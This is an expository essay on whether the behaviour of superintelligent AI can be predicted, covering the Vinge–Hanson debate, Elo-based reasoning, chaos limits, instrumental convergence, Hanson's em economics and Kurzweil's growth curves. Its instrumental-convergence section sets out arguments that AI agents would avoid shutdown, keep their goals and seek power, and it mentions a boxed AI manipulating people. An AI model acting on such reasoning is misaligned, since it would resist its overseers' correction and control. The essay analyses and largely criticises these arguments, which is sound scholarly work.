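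Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the most competitive new minds, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He also pointed out that groups understand things that no single member does. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), a message he had sent to the mailing list in July, he wrote that if a superintelligence were to us as we are to ants, that would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". Vinge saw a wall, but Hanson thought our vision gradually fades into a fog of possibilities, "as usual".

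Hanson makes a good case that we could understand what kind of thing a superintelligence is, but we could understand that without knowing what it will do. I understand the general nature of other people's minds quite well, and they still surprise me constantly. To forecast a superintelligence's behaviour from his argument, we would need to know which facts about a mind determine its behaviour, and theorists have worked on that question a good deal since.

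Damien Sullivan, another commentator, reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine, now called a universal Turing machine, that could carry out any computation any other machine could, if it had the right instructions and enough memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do the same, one small step at a time. People who expect AI generally assume that a mind is a kind of computation. Sullivan (1998) wrote in *Re: The Singularity* that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". If those who expect AI are right about the mind, he argued, a superintelligence would also be a computation, and nothing it did could be beyond a human in principle.

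He added a condition: "Unless we run out of memory." We would also run out of time. By 2010 the fastest computers performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years to do what such a computer did in one second. Sullivan made a similar comparison, to an old processor trying to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day. He insisted that the old processor would still understand the codes, but only after they had changed.

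Working through a computation is also different from understanding it, because someone could follow every step of a long program correctly without knowing what it was for. Sullivan's argument refutes the claim he was targeting, that superhuman thought is intrinsically inaccessible to us, but it doesn't show that anybody could understand such thought soon enough for it to matter.

Sullivan's more useful contribution was to explain that Vinge was worried about a wall beyond which we could not imagine any possibilities at all. Failure to predict is nothing new, since people in 1798 could not predict 1898 and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. Science-fiction writers are wrong about the future all the time, and it does them no harm. Sullivan thought Vinge's claim was plainly false, because we can imagine lots of possibilities and some of them may well come close to the truth. He also thought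 that somebody could probably explain to us whatever does happen.

In the selected messages by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney accepted the comparison with insects. He wrote that insects don't understand anything in our sense, but their instincts contain a model of the world that copes with people fairly well. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and this helps it because some people would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around us because they get the things that matter to them roughly right, even though they can't predict human politics. We might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans even if their mental lives were far beyond us.

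I think this works against strong unknowability, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because an insect can correctly predict some things about people and still miss the fact that decides whether it lives. A butterfly's instincts prepare it for a child with a net but not for a farmer who sprays the field. The insects that thrive around us survived without foreseeing what we would do, and we hear less about the species whose instincts failed them.

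### What counts as a prediction?

The physicist Michael Nielsen concluded that Vinge was using "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". In Nielsen's view, a future is unpredictable only if we have to give every possibility the same probability. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it made sense to think it very likely. If we can give unequal probabilities to different futures after superhuman AI, we can make predictions about them.

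Strong unknowability fails that test because physics and mathematics already rule some futures out. Nielsen's first example was relativity, which makes it very likely that no signal can travel faster than light. Another was a 1982 proof, found by two groups of researchers, that quantum mechanics forbids any device from copying an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so we can discover new limits on future technology without discovering new physics or knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen also cited computer scientists' proof that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

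Nielsen admitted that these limits are "arguably not so interesting". He was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions after superhuman AI, which forecasters struggle to predict even now. Knowing the speed of light doesn't help anyone predict whether their grandchildren will have jobs or a government. Defenders of strong unknowability therefore have the best case if they rely on the word "useful" and limit the claim to matters people care about.

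Yudkowsky defended something close to the strong claim more thoroughly than Vinge did. In his comment he argued that our assumptions about the future come from evolution, large-scale physics and the game theory of mortal beings, and that "None of these principles survive." Asked what life would be like after the Singularity, he answered "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question. Yet he too made a prediction about that future, since he expected the Earth and the Sun to be turned into computing elements.

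He suggested a sensible test. Anyone who makes an argument about life after the Singularity must be able to program it into an AI that starts as a blank slate. An argument based on the limit on signalling passes because it assumes nothing about how people behave. The claim that "there will still be politics" fails until someone shows why minds of another kind would need politics. Bostrom's economic reasoning falls between the two because it assumes that several agents will compete, and Yudkowsky doubted that assumption.

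### What Vinge conceded

Vinge's critics surprised him by mostly accepting that machines might equal humans and objecting instead to his claim that nobody could know what superhumans would be like. People usually told him that machines would never equal humans.

Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two points. He thought the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He considered this position, weak unknowability, "still very credible". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way.

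But he wrote that his intuition still supported the strong claim, even though Hanson's more level-headed picture had come to seem more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He described a superhuman that would fit Hanson's picture. Most of what our minds do is unconscious, and the same might be true of a greater mind. The part that was aware of itself and made the decisions might be no deeper than a human, while an enormous unconscious organisation supplied it with extraordinarily good intuitions. We could imagine being such a creature fairly well.

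Vinge also attached an essay he had written for a science-fiction convention in 1996. In it, billions of linked minds swap knowledge much as bacteria swap genes, and the losers of a competition go on contributing to later solutions. He introduced the essay as one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding "[sic]" and a smiley after the phrase to show that he saw the joke.

Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to speculate beyond the Singularity. Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, had complained that "we cannot predict anything" ends discussion the way "It is the Will of God" does. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself. He added that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition came slowly enough for people to respond. He therefore cannot have believed firmly in strong unknowability.

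Hanson took this as a retreat. On 7 September he wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although "he for some reason still likes to use that word". This was a generous reading, given what Vinge had just said about his intuition. Hanson now thought the dispute was about timing. He said most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge was suggesting that the same degree of change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted an argument for that.

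He found the argument that humans solve problems faster than natural selection does because they can run simulations in their heads, and that computers would run simulations faster still. Hanson objected that economic growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that there might still have been too little computing power to make a difference. Max More, another commentator, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, money and the cooperation of slower minds. If he was right, people would have more time to examine each change before the next one came, and the future would be easier to foresee.

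Vinge didn't supply the missing argument. On 16 September he repeated his two points and said that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson gave up the same day ("O.K. Uncle."). He concluded that Vinge's "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast the changes would follow, but these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

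I think this verdict is a little harsh. Vinge's second point, that other minds would be making the discoveries, is a reason to expect this change to be harder to follow than the arrival of farming or the steam engine. But he never said how much harder, or for whom. On the mailing list, Michael Lorrey argued that people whose intelligence was growing would see further as they went, so the Singularity would always lie ahead of them. Vinge agreed, in a message of 19 September, that someone who became superhuman would be right to see it as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" partly because he doubted that they would still be the same person afterward. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, but we don't usually say that the embryo has learned to see further. So Vinge's claim is about people who stay more or less as they are.

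If weak unknowability means only that we will fail to predict the advances that superintelligences make, it describes the future we have always had. Nobody in 1700 predicted the railway, but an engineer from the future could have explained it to them in an afternoon. The idea is new if some advances would remain baffling even when a patient superintelligence tried to explain them. Hanson and Sullivan expected explanation to succeed, while Vinge's intuition was that it would sometimes fail. Nobody in the 1998 discussion had evidence that could settle the matter.

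The strong claim is harder to defend. It conflicts with Nielsen's physical limits unless its defenders call those limits useless. Vinge himself kept making predictions that it would rule out, and when critics pressed him, he offered an intuition in its favour. Yet he kept using its language. In 2012 he told Education Futures, in *the singularity and schools an interview with vernor vinge*, that his view had not changed since 1993, and he called the coming change "vast and unknowable". In the next sentence he called it "qualitatively different" from past progress, which is the weak claim again.

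### Before and after

In his notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge answered "no" on whether the aftermath of the Singularity can be known and "maybe yes" on the run-up, which suggests a better way to divide the subject. During the run-up, humans still do most of the thinking, and a forecaster can look at what they are working on. Vinge counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers on the various paths to the Singularity, many of whom did not know they were part of the effort.

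In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected signs of the approaching Singularity to include automation taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas spreading faster. In his 1998 replies, he proposed watching how engineers built very large software systems. If they kept to deterministic methods, he would bet that growing complexity would halt progress. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches, the Singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Software methods were a good sign to watch, because engineers now train large artificial neural networks on data instead of writing their rules by hand.

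Vinge was less successful at predicting the route to the Singularity. In a message of 16 September 1998 he ranked the possibilities, though he called doing so foolish. He put a very sudden take-off from networks of many small processors first, and no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complexity, second. The enhancement of human intelligence and a gradual merging of humanity and its machines tied for third. He did not list a stand-alone AI. The run-up may be easier to predict than the aftermath, but it is still difficult, and Vinge expected the final step to surprise even the researchers who took it. In his 1993 essay he imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic and that the team was "just tweaking some parameters".

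Vinge continued to think the aftermath was unknowable, but he changed his analogy. He had long compared the Singularity to the rise of humankind, which was certainly unknowable for the animals that came before us. By 2010 he thought a closer match might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex new forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago. The rise of humankind put one kind of mind above all the others, whereas the Cambrian explosion produced many kinds of creature at once. The new comparison is less useful for judging whether we could understand our successors, since nothing alive in the Cambrian was trying to forecast. But it does raise the question, which Vinge asked, of whether many varieties of mind would get the chance to develop or the first to arrive would block the rest. People can investigate that question before the Singularity happens.

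The notes in which Vinge answered "no" end with an argument about how superintelligences ought to treat us. He wrote that disasters can happen to anybody, so life after the Singularity should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans as "the all-purpose backup". He might be wrong, since the machines might prefer a backup of their own design. But both the argument and the objection start from vulnerability to disaster, which any mind that could be destroyed would share, and neither requires us to think a superintelligence's thoughts.

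## What can be predicted about minds more capable than ours?

A beginner at chess who plays the world champion cannot name the champion's moves in advance, but can say with great confidence who will win. Chess players even have a formula for that confidence. In the Elo system each player has a rating that summarises past results, and a player whose rating is d points higher than an opponent's has an expected score of

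E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings can each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76. With a lead of 400 points the power of ten comes to 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a ten-game match should end at roughly nine points to one. The weaker player can do this sum before the first move, but still has no idea which moves will do the damage.

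In his 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky uses chess to explain how someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing what actions an agent will take to reach it. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2008) asks what it means for him to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the final position, which he expects to be one of the vast number in which Kasparov has won.

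His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend had set out from another part of town. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get there.

One reader objected that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps even when no intelligence is involved. Everyone knows that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, although nobody can calculate its path. Another reader's answer seems right. If you knew the odds for every bounce, you could work out where the ball would finish, but knowing the odds for each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to forecast the game, because you also have to know that he is trying to win.

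### Vingean uncertainty

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry from Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, makes this point more precise with an imaginary chess player. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every move it might make. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5%. Now replace it with RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On any single turn, you would give each move the same probability for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

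Your expectations can differ in this way only because you lack the computing power to follow every line of play to its end. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you suspect that the move is good for a reason you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes it, you assume that it was a bad random choice and try to exploit it.

The Arbital entry uses "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind in which we grow less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of their result as the agent becomes more capable. It explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves, even though the term is named after Vinge, whose intuition favoured that idea.

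*Vingean Reflection*, a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, considers the same problem for a machine. According to the abstract in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a self-improving agent has to reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. Fallenstein and Soares call this observation "the Vingean principle" and the reasoning "Vingean reflection"; they do not use the term "Vingean uncertainty" in the abstract.

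One kind of abstract reasoning is formal proof. The first agent might try to show that its successor will never act without first proving that the action serves the goal. It could then trust the successor without knowing which actions it will take. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why this is difficult. The agent would like to reason that its own thinking is sound and that its successor thinks much as it does, so the successor's thinking must be sound too. But Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently powerful, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that assumes its own soundness in this way falls into contradiction.

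Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results in *Understanding Trust* for agents that weigh probabilities instead of demanding proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the logical obstacle does not apply to such agents. Like the chess beginner who settles for 0.91, such an agent would settle for high confidence in its successor.

The Vingean principle still allows some predictions. A beginner can't predict every move of a stronger chess player, but many individual moves are obvious, such as recapturing when the opponent takes a queen. The Arbital entry also makes an exception for simple, closed domains. An ordinary adult already knows how to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better.

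### What the chess case assumes

The beginner's confidence that the champion will win depends on knowing that the champion wants to win. If the champion had taken a bribe to lose, the Elo formula would predict the wrong winner. The rules of chess define winning, but we have no comparable way to know what a superintelligence would want. The prediction that it will get what it wants therefore gives us little information about the outcome.

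Chess also has fixed rules, so a champion can win only through legal moves. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experimenters knew the goal exactly, and the program achieved it, but someone who had predicted an oscillator would have been wrong about the device. People who worry about superintelligence worry mostly about side effects, and we can predict that a goal will be achieved without being able to predict those.

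Finally, a rating summarizes games already played. Deep Blue's programmers knew in 1996 that it would try to win, but it lost that year's match to Kasparov. It won the rematch, which *Chess and Informatics* lists among the milestones of computer chess, with 58% of the points. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points, which is too small to forecast a single game confidently. A superintelligence would begin with no record, although people could start to build one by watching it work.

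These assumptions explain why chess refutes strong unknowability as a general principle about smarter minds but leaves much of Vinge's worry unanswered. To say anything about a real superintelligence, a forecaster needs knowledge that doesn't depend on knowing its goals, the rules it operates under and its record.

### Limits on any mind

Physics and the theory of computation apply to any mind, whatever it wants. In 1998 Nielsen used them to rule out some futures, though he thought the results were not very interesting. Chaos more directly limits what a superintelligence could do.

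AI Impacts, a research group, has calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, any uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about 5. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the missing information is the ball's exact starting position. Measuring that position five times as precisely would extend the prediction by only one bounce.

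This undermines one kind of story about superintelligence. In AI Impacts' version, a machine locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. No mind could plan such a chain, because chaos would make some step in it unpredictable. But AI Impacts acknowledges that many people don't base their fears on such stories, and they don't need to. The friend driving to the airport can watch the road and correct his course without foreseeing every traffic light, and a pinball player with quick reactions can keep the ball out of the hole without predicting its thirteenth bounce.

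Limits rule things out, but a forecaster can also combine them with a fact about a mind to predict what will happen. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind running 1,000 times as fast as ours, that journey would seem to take more than a minute, and a reply would take as long again. To converse with an apparent delay of no more than a tenth of a second, two such minds would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other. So fast minds that need to talk a lot will probably cluster together, whatever they talk about.

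### Instrumental convergence

The chess argument requires knowing the agent's goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, which would let a forecaster predict some of what they do without knowing their goals. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom stated it in general form in 2012. In Bostrom's account, a means is convergent if it raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The usual examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine can't make paperclips or prove theorems after someone has switched it off, so a machine with either goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If the claim is true, we can know something useful about life after superhuman intelligence, which believers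 in strong unknowability deny.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021. To see the idea, suppose one door leads to a single room where an agent must stay forever, and a second door leads to a corridor with three such rooms. If you know nothing about the agent's tastes, each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that it will take the second door. If the single room represents being switched off, most tastes favour staying on.

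The theorem by Turner and colleagues covers agents that always act optimally as they move forever through a finite set of states. Each state gives a reward, and the agents discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. To represent ignorance of the goal, Turner and colleagues compare each set of rewards with the versions produced by swapping rewards between states. In environments with the right symmetries, keeping options open is the better choice under most of those versions. Real AI systems do not act optimally, and their makers do not choose their goals at random, so the theorem describes these systems only if those differences turn out not to matter much.

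The most thorough attack on the general claim is by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who starts *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by distinguishing what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, he says, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve her own mind or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

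Gallow then supposes that Sia's desires are a random sample from all possible desires and asks which choices they would make rational. He proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But he finds some biases when she has more options or faces a series of choices. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her current desires, and to make choices that give her more options later.

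None of these has to involve survival or power. For instance, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that lets her choose again if she survives. Since more of her possible plans begin with roulette, the bias towards further choices makes her more likely to play it. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

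Gallow's result about pairs of acts is weaker than it looks. Suppose a machine has a hundred possible plans, each equally likely to be the best for its unknown goal, and ninety of them begin with acquiring money. The chance that the best plan begins with acquiring money is 90%, even though no plan has an advantage over any other. Gallow uses the same kind of counting to show that Sia will favour choices that lead to more choices. The practical question is how many of a real machine's promising plans begin with acquiring money, computers or influence, and nobody can learn that from decision theory.

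Gallow's way of sampling desires is also questionable. He treats Sia's liking for one possible world as no guide to her liking for any other. If you learned that she loved a world with a thousand paperclips, you would still know nothing about how she felt about one with a thousand and one. The goals people might give a machine are seldom like that. Replying to critics of a draft, Gallow himself said the distribution of desires was the place to object, and asked them which distribution they would use instead.

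Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends convergence without that assumption. He measures power by the range of results an agent could bring about, including gambles with definite odds. If one position offers every result that another does, and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra results widen the range in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better whatever it wants, it will almost certainly choose that position, and would even accept some small risk to reach it.

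Survival roughly fits this description. A dead agent has only one possible future, and a living agent could usually get much the same future by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. I. J. Good published a closely related theorem the year after his paper on ultraintelligent machines. It shows that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse.

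But real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, as Tarsney says. A machine that spends a year acquiring computers can't spend that year on something else, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney also tried a looser measure, which compares how wide two ranges of results are, regardless of what they contain. With it he could show only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. He also proved that no measure of power that would count as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations such a measure gives no forecast.

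He expects convergence to predict an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that could bring about any result could bring about its favourite, and would have little reason to settle for a smaller range of options. The prediction is therefore strongest for a single machine far ahead of everyone else, and much weaker for one of many machines that have to bargain and compromise.

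Other recent work has mostly sided with Gallow. Goal preservation was the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had largely confirmed, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's conclusion that arguments about power need substantial assumptions about the agents, and suggests that some of these will be technical assumptions about how engineers build the systems. There is still a little truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, but not enough to predict that a superintelligence will fight us for control.

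### Economics and *The Age of Em*

Knowing how intelligent competitors are doesn't help predict which will win if they are equally capable. If two machines have the same Elo rating, the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, however high that rating is. In 1998 Bostrom and Hanson suggested using economic reasoning to predict a world of many rivals, and Hanson published a book of such reasoning, *The Age of Em*, in 2016.

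An "em" is an emulation of a particular human brain. Hanson assumes that engineers will one day scan brains in enough detail, and model brain cells well enough, for a computer to run a copy that behaves as the original person would. He then asks what standard economics and other established fields imply about a society of such copies.

His most important inference is that competition would push an em's wages down to little more than the cost of its hardware, energy and space. As long as an em could earn more than it cost to run, somebody could make a profit by running another copy, and the new copies would compete for the same work and lower wages. The argument relies on competition and cheap copying rather than on how ems think, so it would apply equally to any other software that could do a worker's job.

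Hanson goes on to predict that employers would copy the most productive people, so most ems would descend from fewer than a thousand humans. A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain and live in a dense city, partly because of the signal delays described above. The economy might double every month or so, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. The era might end within a year or two, though a typical em would experience two years as about two thousand.

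The book also partly answers the worry that economics needs separate, lasting persons. Hanson describes "spurs", copies that an em makes for a few hours' work and then retires or deletes, and he treats the decision to create one as an ordinary question of costs and benefits.

Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* to forecast life beyond the supposed horizon, but he could do so largely because his ems are emulations of human minds. They are what Vinge called weakly superhuman, meaning that they think as people do, only faster and in greater numbers. Hanson relies constantly on their having human loyalties, vanity and need for rest. Vinge's claim that we can't predict the future was about minds that differ from ours in kind, and Hanson's forecast stops before such minds appear. He says little about what follows the em era.

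Trained neural networks have since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so much of what Hanson predicted about the psychology of emulated minds may never apply. The argument about wages doesn't depend on emulation, but it could fail if a government limited copying by law or a single dominant machine abolished the market. Hanson claimed only that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of the situations that might arise given his main assumptions, and at least 10% without them.

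### How confident should a forecaster be?

The safest predictions are about what a superintelligence won't be able to do, such as send messages faster than light or predict a pinball's thirtieth bounce. These predictions deserve nearly as much confidence as the science behind them. It is almost as safe to predict that distance will matter more to minds that run faster, if someone builds them and they need to communicate with one another.

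A forecaster can also be fairly confident that a superintelligence with a definite goal would beat people who tried to stop it, in any contest decided by skill. That confidence should be lower where the result depends more on luck, and greater intelligence doesn't help at all in a game of pure chance such as roulette. It is more likely than not that such a machine would accept information, resources and freedom to act if it had to give up little for them. How hard it would work to get them depends on what it would have to give up, and nobody knows what that would be for most machines.

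Wages will probably fall if minds are cheap to copy and competition is unrestricted, but both conditions depend partly on politics. A forecaster who is sure of the economics may still have no idea whether a parliament will ban the copies.

Whether people would survive and live well depends mainly on what the machines want, and none of these arguments can establish that. People will have some influence over what the machines want because they will build the first ones, and they can look for evidence in the systems they build along the way. Gallow ends his paper by asking researchers to investigate what future AI systems will want, if they want anything.

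## Can the path to the Singularity be forecast, as Kurzweil claims?

Kurzweil predicts that AI will match human beings in 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045, by which time people will have made themselves a billion times more intelligent by merging with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He published these dates in 2005 and kept to them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

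Kurzweil is more cautious about what comes after the Singularity. His first book, from the 1980s, ended with machines more intelligent than people, and he found it hard to see past them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) still calls looking beyond the event horizon "difficult, although not impossible". He thinks people can reason abstractly well enough to say something meaningful about life after it, but he doesn't claim to make complete sense of that life. This position is close to weak unknowability.

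Kurzweil's main claim about life after the Singularity is that the new intelligence will still belong to human civilisation, and that its machines will be human without being biological. He expects superhuman intelligences to devotedly serve people who decline to enhance themselves. His graphs don't support this, because nobody can work out what machines will want from the price of computing. The graphs are evidence about the path to the Singularity, and his case that it is predictable depends on them.

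### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that progress compounds because each improvement helps to produce the next. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He thinks biological evolution worked in the same way, with DNA and later brains speeding up what followed.

He then adds a second kind of feedback. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself increases. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s, but by 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth.

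Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Kurzweil says that engineers then switch to another technology, which begins its own S-curve, and that performance across the whole series keeps growing exponentially. He counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

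His main evidence is the price of computation. He plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, adjusted to show how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The formula he fitted to the data is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

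It gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second (slightly less than one a day) for 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000.

He also offers a small mathematical model to explain the trend. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that the power of computers is proportional to W, and that people gain new knowledge at a rate proportional to that power. Together these give

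dW/dt = cW

where c is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the constant becomes a rising number and the growth becomes double exponential. (Kurzweil makes a slip in the algebra here, and his final formula has t² in the exponent. His assumptions do lead to the double exponential he wanted.)

The model depends on the assumption that twice as much computing produces knowledge twice as fast. If the rate instead rises only with the square root of accumulated knowledge, W, then W grows with the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. If the rate rises faster than W does, growth is hyperbolic and the formula gives an infinite W on a definite date.

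The computer scientist Ed Felten considered an even less favourable case in a series of posts for Princeton CITP in January 2018. He supposed that machines improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of their intelligence. Their intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds such diminishing returns "very plausible" in machine design, though he admits that nobody knows. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly that the growth assumptions behind the idea of a singularity lack adequate support.

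Kurzweil has a century of data on the price of computing, so he can forecast it without the model. He needs the model more to forecast machine intelligence, which nobody has charted over the same period.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

To forecast human-level AI from computing prices, Kurzweil estimates the computing power of a brain. In the 2001 essay, he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing power in around 2023. Allowing time for the software, he predicts in the 2005 book that there will be good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer that passes the Turing test by the end of the decade. In that test, judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. Kurzweil has a $20,000 wager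 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who bet that no machine would pass by 2029.

Kurzweil points out that errors in his estimate of the brain make little difference to the date. If the brain were ten times as powerful as he thinks, computers would need only 3.3 more doublings, or about three more years at one doubling a year. An error in the doubling time changes the date much more. Starting from the 2.5 billion calculations of 2000, it takes 23 doublings to reach his figure for a brain. At one doubling a year, $1,000 buys that much computing in 2023, but at one every two years it doesn't until 2046.

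Kurzweil has no comparable curve for software, and he accepts that powerful hardware is not enough. In 2001 he thought the "most compelling scenario" was to copy the human brain's design after scanning it in detail, eventually with microscopic robots travelling through its blood vessels. Engineers have instead made most of their progress by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and images. Kurzweil partly expected this, since he predicted that computers would learn by reading the world's literature. If machines match people by 2029, his date will have been right, but brain scanning will have contributed little.

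The date of 2045 is much more arbitrary. Kurzweil chose it because he projected that machine intelligence would by then be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. A different threshold would give a different date. If that power doubles every year, a threshold of a million would put the Singularity at about 2035, and a threshold of a trillion would put it at about 2055.

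### An exponential has no special point

Kurzweil writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where slow growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no such place. Let a quantity grow as e^(kt), where t is time and k sets the speed. After a further s years, it has become

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) · e^(kt)

The first factor, e^(ks), doesn't depend on t, so moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by a fixed number. Rescaling the vertical axis by that number gives the same picture.

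The knee that people see in an exponential curve comes from the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year graph of it stays near the bottom for about five years and seems to take off around year seven. On a twenty-year graph of the same size, year seven is indistinguishable from zero, and the take-off seems to happen around year seventeen. Kurzweil's illustration covers ten units of time and has a label marking the knee. If he had drawn twenty, he would have had to put the label later.

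Kevin Kenny, commenting on Felten's first post at Princeton CITP, observed that an exponential looks the same wherever you stand on it. Felten argued that there is nothing unusual about exponential growth. His imaginary savings account pays 1% interest, so his money doubles about every 70 years, but he doesn't expect a "wealth explosion". Kurzweil could fairly reply that computing has grown much faster than 1% a year, but a faster exponential has no knee either, because it grows by the same proportion every year.

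Kurzweil has a better answer in his story about a lake. Lily pads double in number every few days, and for months the owner sees only small patches. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water. While he is away, seven doublings multiply the lilies by 128, and he returns to a covered lake and dead fish. The lilies' growth has no special moment, but the lake's limited size makes some moments matter much more than others to the fish.

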